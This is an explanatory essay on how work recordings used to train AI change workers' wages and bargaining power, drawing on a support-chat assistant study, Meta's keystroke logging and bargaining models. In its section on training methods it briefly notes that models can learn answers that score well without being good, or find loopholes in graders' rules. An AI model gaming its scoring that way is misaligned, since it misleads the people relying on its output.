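# Selling Skills Once to Train AI: Effects on Workers' Bargaining Power

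## Hired labour, recorded skill and bargaining power

Companies now train AI systems on records of how people do their jobs, and customer support was one of the first places where researchers could measure the results. In late 2020 and early 2021, a Fortune 500 company that sells business software gave some of its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, an assistant that monitored their text chats with customers and suggested replies. The assistant's maker had trained it on past support chats, with extra weight on chats by top performers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, tracked 5,172 agents, about 1,600 of whom received the assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced ones resolved about 30 percent more. After two months on the job, agents with the assistant did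 as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six months.

Over the years, a top performer has learned when to ask another question before offering a fix, and how to calm a customer who is typing in capitals. The tool has now passed some version of that skill to colleagues she has never met. It did very little for the most skilled agents like her, who got slightly faster while the quality of their chats slipped a little. She still has her skill, but the company has a usable copy of part of it and will keep that copy if she leaves. When she next asks for a raise, will she have less leverage, and if so, how much less?

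Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not answer this because they had no data on individual pay, they studied one tool in one company, and the tool advised agents rather than replacing them. They estimated that the company could handle the same number of customer problems with 12 percent fewer hours of work. They also pointed out that an agent's value to the company now included the training examples she produced. Agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for targets such as chats per hour, a system with no obvious way to pay them for those examples.

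Work data is the general term for such records: demonstrations, recordings, logs, documents and labelled examples that show how a job gets done.

### Why employers have had to rent skill

Much of what a good worker knows is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have not written down and often cannot fully state. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described it with the line "We know more than we can tell", which the MIT economist David Autor quotes in *LAIbor Economics* (2026). Autor contrasts tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, meaning fully specified rules and procedures.

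Employers have tried to extract this knowledge from workers at least since the Industrial Revolution, using time studies, manuals and coaching, but the process is slow. Managers at the support company met each agent once a week, but they could review only a small fraction of the chats, and many just told agents to reduce their handling time without showing them how. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) surveyed 1,039 full-time US workers. In areas such as client contact and project management, more than 80 percent reported expertise that their employer had no record of. That figure is probably too high, since people may well overestimate how much only they know and 72 percent of the sample managed somebody, but even half of it would be a lot of unrecorded expertise.

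Knowledge of that kind leaves with the worker. Industry estimates put yearly turnover in contact centres at 60 percent, and the cost of losing each US agent at $10,000 to $20,000. Contracts do not help much, because an employer cannot write a requirement for a skill it cannot describe, and a worker cannot bind herself to an employer for the rest of her working life. Cullen and colleagues therefore describe firms as "renting" expertise one period of employment at a time, with a new negotiation each period.

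The limits on a worker's time also strengthen her bargaining position. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) gives the example of an accountant, whose hour spent on one task is unavailable for any other. The support agents spent around 40 minutes on a chat and could handle only two or three customers at once. An employer who wanted more of a good agent's work had to pay for more of her hours or find another agent as good.

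Skill commands a price only while it is scarce. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare crossing guards, whose median US earnings are $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, whose median is $137,380. By their definition, expertise has economic value when it serves a goal that has market value and few people have it. Both jobs prevent traffic deaths, but far fewer people can direct aircraft.

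### What stays behind after the worker leaves

Data is non-rival, meaning that many people can use it at once without using it up. Jones and Tonetti illustrate this by imagining that every car worker in the economy could use the whole industry's stock of machines at the same moment. This is impossible with machines, but a single collection of a million labelled images can train any number of systems at once. A recorded chat can help ten thousand agents on the same afternoon, in offices where its author has never worked.

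An employer can also keep using a worker's recorded skill after the worker leaves. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented but realistic case. A support worker rejects an unsuitable AI reply and grants the customer a hardship exception instead. The system logs her correction, a quality team approves it as a model answer, and developers later use it to tune a new assistant. When she quits, she can still judge hardship cases as well as before, but she loses access to the assistant she helped to train, while the company keeps it.

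Engineers carry knowledge with them when they change jobs, as Jones and Tonetti observe, so ideas eventually spread even if the first employer objects. A company can control data more easily, because it can encrypt the data and monitor who uses it.

Non-rivalry benefits whoever holds the copy, who need not be the employer. A worker who owned the recordings of her work could sell them to competing companies and still have them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, which deals with consumers' data rather than workers', giving people ownership of the data they generate leads to an outcome close to the best possible, partly because they sell it widely while firms hoard it.

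It is also hard to say who owns the recording. The agent's chats contain the company's product details and its customers' private information, and she learned some of her best techniques from colleagues during paid hours. Ekelhart and colleagues accept these points and conclude that such a recording is a joint product, and that neither side can enforce a claim to it until someone can separate their contributions.

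### How two sides split a gain

Whether any of this costs the agent money depends on how pay is settled, which two ideas from bargaining theory largely explain. An example without computers can illustrate both.

A hotel depends on an old boiler that only one mechanic in town understands. With her looking after it, the hotel makes $900 a week before paying her. Without her, it has to close the upper floors and makes $300. If she turns the hotel down, she can earn $200 a week elsewhere. Each side's fallback position is what it gets if they reach no agreement, which is $300 for the hotel and $200 for the mechanic. Economists call this the outside option or the disagreement point.

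Together they have $900 a week, and apart they have $500, so an agreement creates a gain of $400. The bargaining share, written γ (gamma), is the fraction of that gain that goes to the worker, somewhere between 0 and 1. If γ is one half, she gets her $200 fallback plus $200 of the gain, a wage of $400. In general:

wage = worker's fallback + γ × (joint value − firm's fallback − worker's fallback)

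The bargaining share γ stands for everything that makes one side a tougher negotiator, such as labour law, the state of the job market or a union. The fallback positions can change while γ stays the same. Suppose a second, less skilled mechanic comes to town, and the hotel could make $500 a week after paying him. The first mechanic is as skilled as before and bargains as hard, but the gain from hiring her is now only $200, so her wage drops to $300. If the hotel could make $700 after paying the newcomer, there would be no gain to split, and she would get $200, the same as anywhere else.

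Her own fallback has the opposite effect. Without the newcomer, if the local hospital offers her $400 a week, the hotel has to pay her $500 to keep her.

### Three ways work data reaches a firm

The talk of workers "selling" their skills to AI developers covers three quite different arrangements, and only one of them is strictly a sale.

In a deliberate sale, a person makes or hands over work data for a price attached to the data itself. The US data workers in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, do this for a living, as companies hire them to help build AI systems. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a smaller case from a later round of research by Cullen and colleagues, who offered people on a paid survey platform $10 for the use of answers they had already given.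 A sale is one-time when a single payment lets the buyer use the data from then on without paying or asking again. The alternative is a recurring payment, such as a royalty or a share of revenue, which continues for as long as the data or its products are in use.

Far more people supply work data as a by-product of a job, when their employer records the work and the record turns out to be useful for training. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, report that 81.3 percent of survey respondents in UK telecoms and finance call centres face constant voice recording, typically with software that rates the emotional tone of the call. Those employers are scoring their staff, but the recordings could also be used to train a replacement. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 OECD survey in which 75 percent of US firms collected data on workers through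 monitoring tools, and 90 percent of those firms gave workers no way to opt out.

Some employers now record their employees' work with the stated aim of training AI. In April 2026 Meta announced a tool that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks. Meta said that agents meant to do everyday tasks on computers "need real examples of how people actually use them" (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). After more than 1,500 people signed a petition against the tool, Meta let staff pause the logging for up to half an hour at a time or ask for an exemption. In late June the company paused the programme after it had exposed sensitive data to the whole workforce (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*).

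Factory workers have even less say. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a textile factory in Karur, India, while a GoPro records every movement of her hands. She earns $90 a month and did not know what the footage was for until the reporter told her.

When work data comes from a job in this way, workers receive no payment for it beyond their wage. US law gives employees no general right over data from their own work, and most workers have not thought to object. Cullen and colleagues asked people whether an employer who pays for the work should also have the right to its by-products, including recordings of how workers do it. Among those who had not first watched a video about AI training on such data, only 14 percent disagreed.

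The remaining arrangement is the licensing of existing works, such as books, films, photographs, software and maps. This is not a sale either, because the owner permits their use but keeps ownership. The owner is often not the person whose skill produced the works. Under the US "work for hire" doctrine, whatever an employee produces within the scope of the job belongs to the employer, so a company that licenses its archive need not pay the staff who created the works in it. A freelance illustrator who kept her copyright is in a much better position, since she can refuse or hold out for a recurring payment. The value of that right is uncertain while copyright law on AI training remains unsettled.

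Workers whose skill is recorded in training data can name a price in a deliberate sale, but in a licence only if they own the work. A call-centre agent or an apron packer, whose data is a by-product of the job, can accept the employer's terms, quit, or quietly withhold some skill. One policy that Cullen and colleagues presented to workers would forbid firms to train AI on by-product data. Developers would then have to hire people specifically to produce training data, so the data would come from a deliberate sale.

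### The strong claim and the weak claim

The claim that workers lose their bargaining power by selling their skill once has a strong version, in which one sale ends that power, and a weak version, in which each sale lowers it.

Suppose the hotel pays the mechanic $2,000 to film her at work for a month. In the strong version, a handyman can follow the film well enough for the hotel to make $700 a week without her. Her weekly wage falls from $400 to $200, so the $2,000 makes up for only ten weeks of the loss. Because a film is non-rival, the hospital and every other building with an old boiler could also get a copy, and her fallback of $200 would then fall as well.

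In the weak version, the film raises what the hotel would make without her only from $300 to $360 a week. This reduces her leverage, and her wage falls from $400 to $370. At $30 a week, her losses would take more than a year to reach the $2,000. She might reasonably take that deal or ask for more, so the price and its terms matter as much as the loss of leverage.

The strong claim holds only if the recording captures nearly everything the employer pays for, the job stays the same afterwards, and other employers get the data or something just as good. Otherwise the worker can take her skill to another employer. The support company's assistant met none of these conditions in full. It made no suggestions on topics where it had too little training data, and it worked in a setting where the product and the customers' questions were fairly stable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also worried that top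 agents who rely on its suggestions would contribute fewer original solutions, leaving later versions worse at new problems. But the assistant ran on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, so its limits are poor evidence of what a current system could learn from the same chats.

The weak claim is much more plausible, but it isn't always true either, because a recording can raise what the worker produces as well as what the firm can do without her. If the mechanic studies her own film and runs the boiler so well that the hotel makes $1,000 a week with her, then even with the hotel's fallback at $360, the gain is $440 and her wage rises to $420. Novice support agents may have been in this position, since the assistant made them far more productive. The top performers, who supplied the best examples and got almost no benefit from the tool, seem closer to the mechanic whose film went to the handyman.

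## How recordings of work become a reusable AI system

The hotel earns nothing from a film of the mechanic at work until a person or a computer can learn the job from it. To teach a computer, a developer has to turn the recording into examples, train a model on them, and pay for computing every time the model does the job. These steps determine how much of a worker's skill the company gets and how often it has to return to workers for more.

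### Recording and labelling

Developers usually start with records the workplace already stores. In customer service, these are call audio and chat transcripts. For office work, Cullen and colleagues describe software that records an employee clicking through applications, copying data between forms and generating reports, then builds a bot that repeats the routine. Someone has to clean these records before training, typically by removing duplicates, broken files and private details such as card numbers.

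Chat records show what agents did, but not which of them did it well. The firm that built the support company's assistant therefore labelled the chats with their outcomes, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. It also flagged chats by agents whom the company considered top performers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that top agents often ask more questions before they settle on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but stops them from solving the wrong problem. If chats with more early questions end in solved problems more often, the model can learn that pattern from the labels, and the company gets some of the top agents' tacit knowledge without anyone having to write it down.

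### Four ways to train on human work

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. This teaches it grammar and a great deal about the world, but little about a particular company's payroll software. Developers then teach it job-specific skills, mostly through four methods that they often combine.

Imitation learning is the most direct method. Each example pairs a situation with the action an expert took in it, such as a camera image and the next movement of the hand. The developer adjusts the model to minimize the total difference between its predicted actions and the expert's across all the recorded pairs. The recordings cover only the situations that experts got into. A robot that drifts a few millimetres off the expert's path is in a situation missing from the recordings, so its next prediction is worse and the errors build up. A common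 remedy is to let the model work while an expert watches and takes over when it goes wrong. The developer then uses these corrections in the next round of training. One batch of demonstrations may be enough for a simple, stable task, but developers need experts several times when small errors grow.

Fine-tuning on expert examples applies the same idea to a model that already has general knowledge. The developer continues its training on a much smaller set of good work, like solved support chats or well-written reports. Some examples come from archives, and experts write others to order. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes reporters hired by AI companies to write chatbot answers and judge whether existing ones are accurate and natural. A good set of examples stays useful until the product, the law or the house style changes,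 so this method comes closest to needing a worker only once.

With human ratings, people compare two answers and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a second model that gives any answer a score, usually by assuming that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict an even split among raters, and a one-point lead for answer A predicts that about 73 percent would pick it. The developer then adjusts the main model to produce answers with high scores. The support assistant went through a similar stage, which favoured empathetic replies and relevant technical documents and discouraged unprofessional language. The scoring model can grade millions of answers without further work from the raters. But the main model gradually learns to write answers unlike any the raters saw, and these sometimes score well without being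 good, so developers usually collect new ratings.

Practice environments train a model without having it copy people. The model attempts a task repeatedly, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the better scores more likely. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes simulated office computers, with an email inbox, a Slack account and a web browser, in which firms might train a system to do an entire white-collar job. The grader needs rules, which experts can write. A payroll specialist, for example, might set the task of arranging a wage deduction for child support and give points for the right legal limit, the right start date and a clear message to the employer. The grader can then apply rules she wrote in an afternoon to a hundred thousand attempts, and since the model isn't imitating her, it may end up better at the task than she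 is. Developers need her again if the law changes, if the model finds a loophole in her rules, or if it gets full marks every time and can't learn any more from them.

Ratings and grading rules thus create more repeat work than archives of examples do, though developers can now train some systems with very little human data. Repeat work also gives individual workers limited security, because a developer that needs a payroll specialist again next year can hire a different one. Longreads recommends an account of the trade in which a chemist found work demonstrating poker and singing for AI, and each job lasts only until the machines have learned the task.

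### What the assistant took from the top agents

The support company introduced its assistant gradually, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure its effect. Only two people ran the three-hour introductory session, so members of the same team started at different times. On the average team, 5 percent of agents had access in October 2020 and about 70 percent had it by January 2021. The researchers compared the change in each agent's results after she got the assistant with the change over the same months among agents without it, adjusting for experience. Managers chose the order, so the timing was not random, but the 22 agents whom the company had picked at random for an earlier pilot showed similar gains.

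The 15 percent average gain meant that agents solved 0.3 more problems an hour, up from about two. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth solved no more problems per hour. The quality of the top agents' chats fell slightly, perhaps because the suggestions distracted them or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that such tools can disrupt the work of top agents.

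This pattern is what one would expect if the assistant was passing the top agents' habits on to everyone else, and the text of the chats also supports this explanation. Among agents with the assistant, the similarity in meaning between low-skilled and high-skilled agents' chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical. Agents also appear to have learned some of the top agents' skills themselves. When the software crashed, those who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before it arrived, although the estimates are noisy because crashes were rare.

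The company did not pay the top agents for any of this, though many had kept spreadsheets of phrases that worked well. Lindsey Raymond, one of the study's three authors, told Bloomberg that they were doing an additional service for the firm "but they're not being compensated for it", according to Employee Benefit News' *Generative AI boosts worker productivity 14%, study finds*. Raymond added that they may even have lost money, since their incentives depended on their performance relative to their peers, who had just improved. Managers put bonuses at 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's pay, so the loss could be substantial. They also thought the assistant might have raised bonuses, at least until the company reset its targets. Without pay records, nobody can tell which effect was larger. Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the same article that a sensible company would pay its best agents a higher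 premium, because their skill now reaches the whole organisation.

The company kept using its top agents' chats to build new versions of the assistant, but it may not have needed the newer chats. Agents who started on a later version gained about as much in their first month as those who started on an earlier one. This is some evidence that most of the value lay in the chats the company already had, though the comparison covers only a few months, when the product was stable.

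### What one more use costs

Collecting the data and training the model are costs that the developer pays up front, however many people later use the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million. Each further use costs some computing, plus whatever the vendor charges and the time it takes to train the user. The average cost of a use is therefore

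up-front cost ÷ number of uses + cost of one more use

Suppose a company spends $1 million preparing its chats and training a model, and each assisted chat then costs 10 cents. The average cost is $1.10 per chat over a million chats and 20 cents over ten million. A second top agent, by contrast, would want about the same wage as the first.

Each additional use of the AI system costs a small amount. The support company set a limited budget for its assistant and stopped adding agents when it reached the number in its contract. When an agent with access left, the company gave her licence to someone new. Farboodi and colleagues build the same constraint into a model of the whole economy, in which data never wears out and data from one task can improve AI on related ones. Even so, people in the model keep doing some tasks for a long time because paying them is cheaper than paying for computing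 at the going price. This result is theoretical and covers the whole economy, so it is weak evidence about any particular job.

### Clicks at Meta

Meta's logging programme, the Model Capability Initiative, turned employees' ordinary computer work into training data for its AI models. According to Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the software ran on the work applications of US-based employees and took occasional snapshots of their screens. Meta wanted to improve its models at tasks they handled badly, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. An internal memo told employees that they could help "simply by doing their daily work".

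Meta did not describe its training method, but a screenshot followed by the employee's next click records a situation and an action, which is what imitation learning needs. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, also wanted agents to use employees' corrections. He described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them, and the agents notice where employees felt the need to step in. Employees would keep supplying data, but if the plan worked, they would step in less and less.

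Meta said it would not use the logs to assess performance. But it was also planning to lay off 10 percent of its workforce starting May 20, so staff had reason to wonder about other uses. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that US federal law sets no limit on monitoring workers. Valerio De Stefano of York University in Toronto thought the programme would probably break European data protection law.

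In September, almost three months after the pause, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended. The logging lasted about two months, so the episode is much better evidence of what employers want to collect than of what a model can learn from the data.

### Recording a surgeon's hands

Physical skill is harder to record because hand-held tools don't normally log their movements. Surgical robots do, but only when a surgeon operates through one. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) instead mounted recording equipment on the instruments, so the demonstrations required no robot. Its robot learned from those recordings how to remove an appendix through two-handed keyhole surgery, then performed the operation in a living body.

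The method of recording may matter more than this one operation. If instruments can log their own movements, hospitals could collect demonstrations during routine operations, much as call centres collect chats. Surgeons would then face the same questions as support agents about data produced as a by-product of their work.

Surgical assistants may face such systems sooner. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), researchers trained robots for suture following, which means managing the thread while the surgeon stitches. They used a modest number of demonstrations and widely available open-source hardware, and tested the robots with a surgeon in a live trial.

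### What the recordings miss

A recording shows the action an expert took but not the ones she considered and rejected. Some of her reasoning may show up indirectly in the outcomes, but some never enters the company's systems. Cullen and colleagues asked workers about job-relevant information in their personal email, private chats and AI prompt histories. The support agents' spreadsheets of phrases are the same kind of information.

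The call-centre results suggest that rare cases protect human experts less than they appear to. The assistant shortened chats by about 10 percent on payroll and account access, which together made up half of all chats. It shortened them by 14 percent on moderately rare topics and by 11 percent on the rarest tenth. A problem that one agent meets twice a year may turn up hundreds of times in the company's archive, because the archive pools everybody's chats. Even the rarest tenth of the study's three million chats amounts to 300,000. The main gap is in problems that are new to everyone, such as a bug that appeared this morning. Even when it was working normally, the assistant offered no suggestion in 30 to 40 percent of chats.

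Relationships are harder to judge from this evidence. The support company assigned each customer to whichever agent was free, so hardly any customers had a regular agent. Requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter once agents had the assistant, which means a tool can help a stranger seem competent. The study could not test whether it could keep a client who has trusted the same accountant for fifteen years.

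Legal responsibility doesn't transfer with a recording either. The agents were still responsible for every message they sent, and a robot does not hold a surgeon's licence. Rules like these keep a qualified person in the job but seldom require the most skilled one. An employer could therefore choose a cheaper, less experienced person to sign off the work and give her a system trained on recordings of the expert.

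## How a recording lowers the worker's next wage

An employer that can get by with a cheaper worker and a trained AI system has less to lose when its expert asks for a raise. Cullen and colleagues modeled how this affects the expert's pay, using one firm and its workers. Their September 2025 draft gives the equations, and a March 2026 revision keeps the same bargaining argument, judging by the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary.

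### Two rounds of bargaining

The model has two periods, representing the present and the future. In each period, the firm bargains with every worker over whether to employ her and at what wage. The workers it hires decide how much of their knowledge to use on the job, and then the firm collects the output and pays the wages. Between the periods, the firm trains an AI system on records of what the workers did.

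θ (theta) is the most a worker can produce in a period. AI quality, α (alpha), is how much the firm can produce in her job without her, whether software does all the work or a novice does it with an AI assistant. For each job the firm uses whichever produces more, so an AI system that is worse than the worker adds nothing to her output.

Since the firm can't write a contract for know-how it hasn't yet recorded, it offers the worker one wage regardless of how much she reveals. The two sides also can't fix the second period's wage in advance, because the firm can't commit to employing her for life and she can't commit to staying. Even if a manager sincerely promises that her pay will never fall, the firm gains by renegotiating once the AI system works, and no contract prevents it.

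Each worker negotiates separately with the firm, and both sides treat the firm's other deals as settled. They split the gain according to the bargaining share γ, as the hotel and the mechanic did. Unlike the mechanic, the worker earns nothing if she turns the job down, so her fallback is zero.

### A wage cut from a system the firm never uses

Without AI, the firm gets nothing from an unfilled job, so the whole of θ is a gain from hiring her. With AI, the firm gets α from the unfilled job, and hiring her adds only the difference:

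wage without AI = γθ

wage with AI = γ(θ − α), or zero once α reaches θ

A worker who produces $100,000 a year and gets half of what the firm gains by employing her earns $50,000 without AI. Suppose the firm then trains a system that could produce $60,000 a year in her job. If she left, the firm would now lose only $40,000 of output, so they split that amount and her wage drops to $20,000. She still produces $100,000, but the firm's share rises from $50,000 to $80,000, even though it never uses the system in her job.

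She can't recover the loss by bargaining harder. Even if she claimed the entire gain, she would earn $40,000, less than she earned before with half.

The loss is γα, so it doesn't depend on her own skill. A colleague who produces $70,000 would also lose $30,000, and her wage would fall from $35,000 to $5,000. Danielle Li, who co-developed the model, told the New York Times in remarks reprinted by MIT News that workers earn their pay because their skill is rare, and that "A.I. allows the skill to live outside of people".

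Some older evidence suggests that a technology can lower wages before firms adopt it. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, combined US survey data on wages with an index of how easily machines could take over each occupation. He found that the threat of automation alone lowered wages, and did so more in labour markets with stronger unions. This fits a loss of γα, which is larger for workers with a larger bargaining share. But his study covers automation in general, and the threatened occupations may differ from others in ways that also hold down pay. Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power*, add the same threat to a business cycle model, where it helps explain why wages move so little while unemployment swings so much.

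### A fair price for one recording

Suppose the firm buys the recording openly, with a single payment. The worker loses $30,000 a year. If the loss lasts ten years and she can earn 5 percent on her savings, the payment that makes up for it is

$30,000 × (1 − 1/1.05¹⁰) / 0.05 ≈ $232,000

or 4.6 years of her old wage. If the loss lasted 25 years, the price would be about $423,000. It also rises with the quality of the AI system:

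| What the AI system could produce in her job each year | Her wage | Her yearly loss | Break-even price over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $35,000 | $15,000 | $116,000 |
| $60,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $232,000 |
| $90,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 | $347,000 |
| $100,000 or more | $0 | $50,000 | $386,000 |

These prices are for a case where the firm would have no AI system without her recording. If the firm could train the system almost as well on her colleagues' recordings, refusing to sell would protect much less of her wage.

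The firm saves $30,000 a year on her wage, so $232,000 is also the most it would pay if it used the system only to bargain with her. One side can then profit from the sale only at the other's expense. Both can gain only if the recording is useful elsewhere, for instance in jobs the firm can't fill or where people produce less than the system does.

Suppose they agree on $232,000, and five years later a better training method raises the system's output in her job from $60,000 to $100,000, using the same recording. Her wage falls to zero, and she loses $50,000 a year for the remaining five years. A price of about $300,000 would have covered all her losses, so she is $68,000 short, in money at the time of the sale. This could easily happen because, as Cullen and colleagues point out, records that look uninformative today may become valuable as methods improve.

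The two sides could allow for this in the price. If they both saw one chance in four of the improvement, a fair price would be about $249,000. She would then be $51,000 short if the system improved and $17,000 ahead if it did not. The firm takes the opposite risk, but it may be able to spread that risk across recordings from hundreds of people in different jobs. She has only one career, and her payment falls short in the case where her wage disappears.

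Even a price that exactly covers her lost wages doesn't restore the bargaining power she lost through the recording. Having $232,000 in the bank may help her hold out longer in next year's negotiation, but if she walks out, the firm now loses $20,000 a year in profit, down from $50,000 before the recording. She therefore has less leverage to refuse weekend work or a second set of clients, and the price didn't compensate her for those demands.

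A recurring payment could remove the risk. If the firm paid her γα every year on top of her wage, she would get $50,000 a year both before and after the improvement. Her wage would fall from $20,000 to zero, and the payment would rise from $30,000 to $50,000. The two sides would have to agree each year on what the system could produce without her, which the firm knows much better than she does. She would also depend on the firm to keep paying, unless she could withdraw the recording. Withdrawing it would return the firm's fallback to zero, as long as the firm had no good substitute from her colleagues.

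### The hold-up problem with the roles reversed

For decades, economists have studied a similar trap called the hold-up problem. One side makes an investment it can't take back, and the other side then uses this to demand better terms.

Suppose a factory owner could buy a machine for $60,000 that would bring in $100,000, but only if her unionised workers run it. Once she has bought it, she can't recover the $60,000, and the union can demand half of the $100,000. She would get back only $50,000, so she doesn't buy the machine, even though it would bring in $40,000 more than it cost. *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (Grout, 1984) analyses this problem in wage bargaining and finds that, without binding contracts, a firm facing a union with any power invests less, as if capital cost more than its purchase price.

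In what Cullen and colleagues call a "dynamic hold-up problem", the worker makes the investment. She reveals how she does her job and can't take it back, and the firm uses that knowledge to bargain down her wage. Workers who see this coming hold back knowledge, much as Grout's firms hold back investment. But Ekelhart and colleagues note that a worker who relies on an AI assistant may have to correct it to get her own work done, and her corrections teach it. A worker who has been recorded is also in a worse position than the factory owner. The union wants a large share of what the machine earns but still needs the owner and her machine, whereas the recording makes the firm need the worker less.

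Until now, workers have had some protection because their skills couldn't be separated from them. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1994) studies an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money but can't commit to staying with the project. Because she might quit at any time, there is a limit to how much she can owe the investor. The freedom to quit makes it harder for her to borrow, but it is an employee's main source of bargaining power. A recording weakens that power because the firm can keep using it after the worker leaves.

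In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) apply this theory to AI, using the manager of a franchised café as one example. If she owns the shop and the ovens, learning the neighbourhood's tastes also raises what she could earn if talks with the franchiser failed. As long as only she can hold that knowledge, it is efficient for her to own the café too, because ownership gives her more reason to keep learning. Once AI has turned the knowledge into data that headquarters can hold, it may be more efficient for the franchiser to own everything, if coordinating the cafés is valuable enough. The manager would then have no shop of her own to fall back on, and less reason to get to know her customers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people in her position to lose bargaining power and invest less in their skills. They accept that some knowledge is hard to record, but expect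 the amount to shrink as AI improves.

An expert can partly protect herself by recording one procedure at a time and having the firm pay for each before she starts the next. A firm that cheats her then loses the remaining recordings. This works only while she still has something valuable to record.

### The worker whose data the firm can't replace

Cullen and colleagues make an exception for a worker whose data are crucial to the AI system. If workers can't hold back knowledge, or would lose too much by doing so, this worker might command a first-period wage high enough to more than make up for her later losses.

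The running example shows how high this wage could be. Suppose the firm can get the system only by employing her this year, both sides know it, and the second period again stands for ten years. Taking the job will lower her later pay by $30,000 a year, so she won't accept unless the first wage covers the loss. In the model she gets $282,000 for the first year. That is her usual $50,000 plus the break-even price of $232,000, which only makes up for the pay she loses later.

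The crucial worker gains overall if the system is also useful in other jobs. Suppose two colleagues each produce $40,000 a year and earn $20,000, and their own work would add nothing to the system. If the system can produce $60,000 a year in each of their jobs, the firm gains $20,000 of output per job and saves $20,000 in wages. The crucial worker also gets half of these gains, which raises her first-year wage to about $591,000, with part of the increase coming from her colleagues' lost wages.

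Few firms are likely to pay a wage like this. The firm would have to know whose knowledge matters before recording it. The worker would also have to know that her knowledge matters, and only 9.5 percent of the people Cullen and colleagues surveyed correctly answered all three questions about how AI developers use human-generated data. She would also have to be hard to replace as a source. The support company knew who its top performers were but paid them nothing extra for their chats, perhaps because it had many top performers and already had the chats.

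### Other employers, other jobs and other rules

In the model, a worker who dislikes the wage has nowhere else to go. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), skills are instead general and easy to observe, so the wider labour market sets a wage for each skill level that any employer has to pay. A recording that only her employer holds can't push her pay below that wage. Felli and Roberts (1999), in *Competition and Hold-ups*, found that competition for partners among firms and among workers may also solve the hold-up problem. But this protection weakens if every employer can buy the recording, as with the film of the mechanic.

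Even so, her wage need not fall to zero. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms bid for workers and can also use machines, so a worker with exactly the AI's capabilities is worth the cost of one machine to a firm. Workers who are perfect substitutes for AI likewise earn the price of AI in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026). Cullen and colleagues get zero because running the AI costs nothing in their model. If a system that matched the worker cost $15,000 a year to run, the firm would make $85,000 without her, and she would earn $7,500. With several firms competing for her, she could get up to $15,000. These low wages would fall further as computing got cheaper.

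Measuring AI quality with a single number is also a simplification. The workers in *Organizing Intelligence* differ in competence and in how well they coordinate with others. In one illustration, a small firm bids the most for a worker who is more competent than the AI but worse at coordination, and a large firm bids the most for a worker with the opposite strengths. In another, the productive workers leave employment while the coordinators keep their jobs, although wages fall for both groups.

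The option of another job can limit the worker's loss. Suppose the worker in the example could earn $20,000 a year elsewhere. Her wage is then $60,000 without AI and $30,000 once the system can produce $60,000, so she still loses $30,000. But if the system comes to match her completely, she leaves and earns $20,000, a loss of $40,000 instead of $50,000. Better systems might also make other jobs easier to find. *Robots or Workers?*, an earlier version of Leduc and Liu's work, argues that the option to automate encourages firms to create more jobs, because a vacancy is more valuable to a firm that can fill it with either a worker or a machine.

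The wage formula is open to dispute. Cullen and colleagues count whatever the firm could make without the worker as its fallback, so any improvement in the AI system lowers her wage. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, called this treatment of outside options naive. In their analysis, an outside option affects the deal only if one side would otherwise leave to take it, and this prediction did well in their experiment. Under their rule, the firm and the worker start from an even split of the $100,000. The firm could make $60,000 without her, so she has to let it keep that much, and she earns $40,000 rather than $20,000. The break-even price falls from $232,000 to $77,000. A system that produced less than $50,000 would not affect her wage.

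Which rule fits depends on whether the firm can use the system during a dispute. If it must first dismiss her for good and reorganise the work, $40,000 is the better estimate. If it can use the system during the talks, it makes $60,000 a year while she earns nothing, and her wage will be closer to $20,000. Software that her colleagues already use is quick to switch on, so Cullen and colleagues' formula probably suits it better than it would suit a machine that takes a year to install.

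The model also keeps the worker's bargaining share fixed, although AI could change it too. If the $60,000 system is in place and she has no other job to go to, she would get $12,000 a year with a share of 0.3 and $32,000 with a share of 0.8.

She would do better if her job changed so that she could produce more. To earn her old wage with the same share, she would have to raise her output from $100,000 to $160,000 a year, an increase equal to what the system can produce without her.

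## Why workers who sell separately get less

The worker in those examples bargained alone, and the firm usually had no other way to build its AI system. But most workers have colleagues who do the same job. A call centre that can't get one agent's recordings can train on another agent's, which limits what either can charge.

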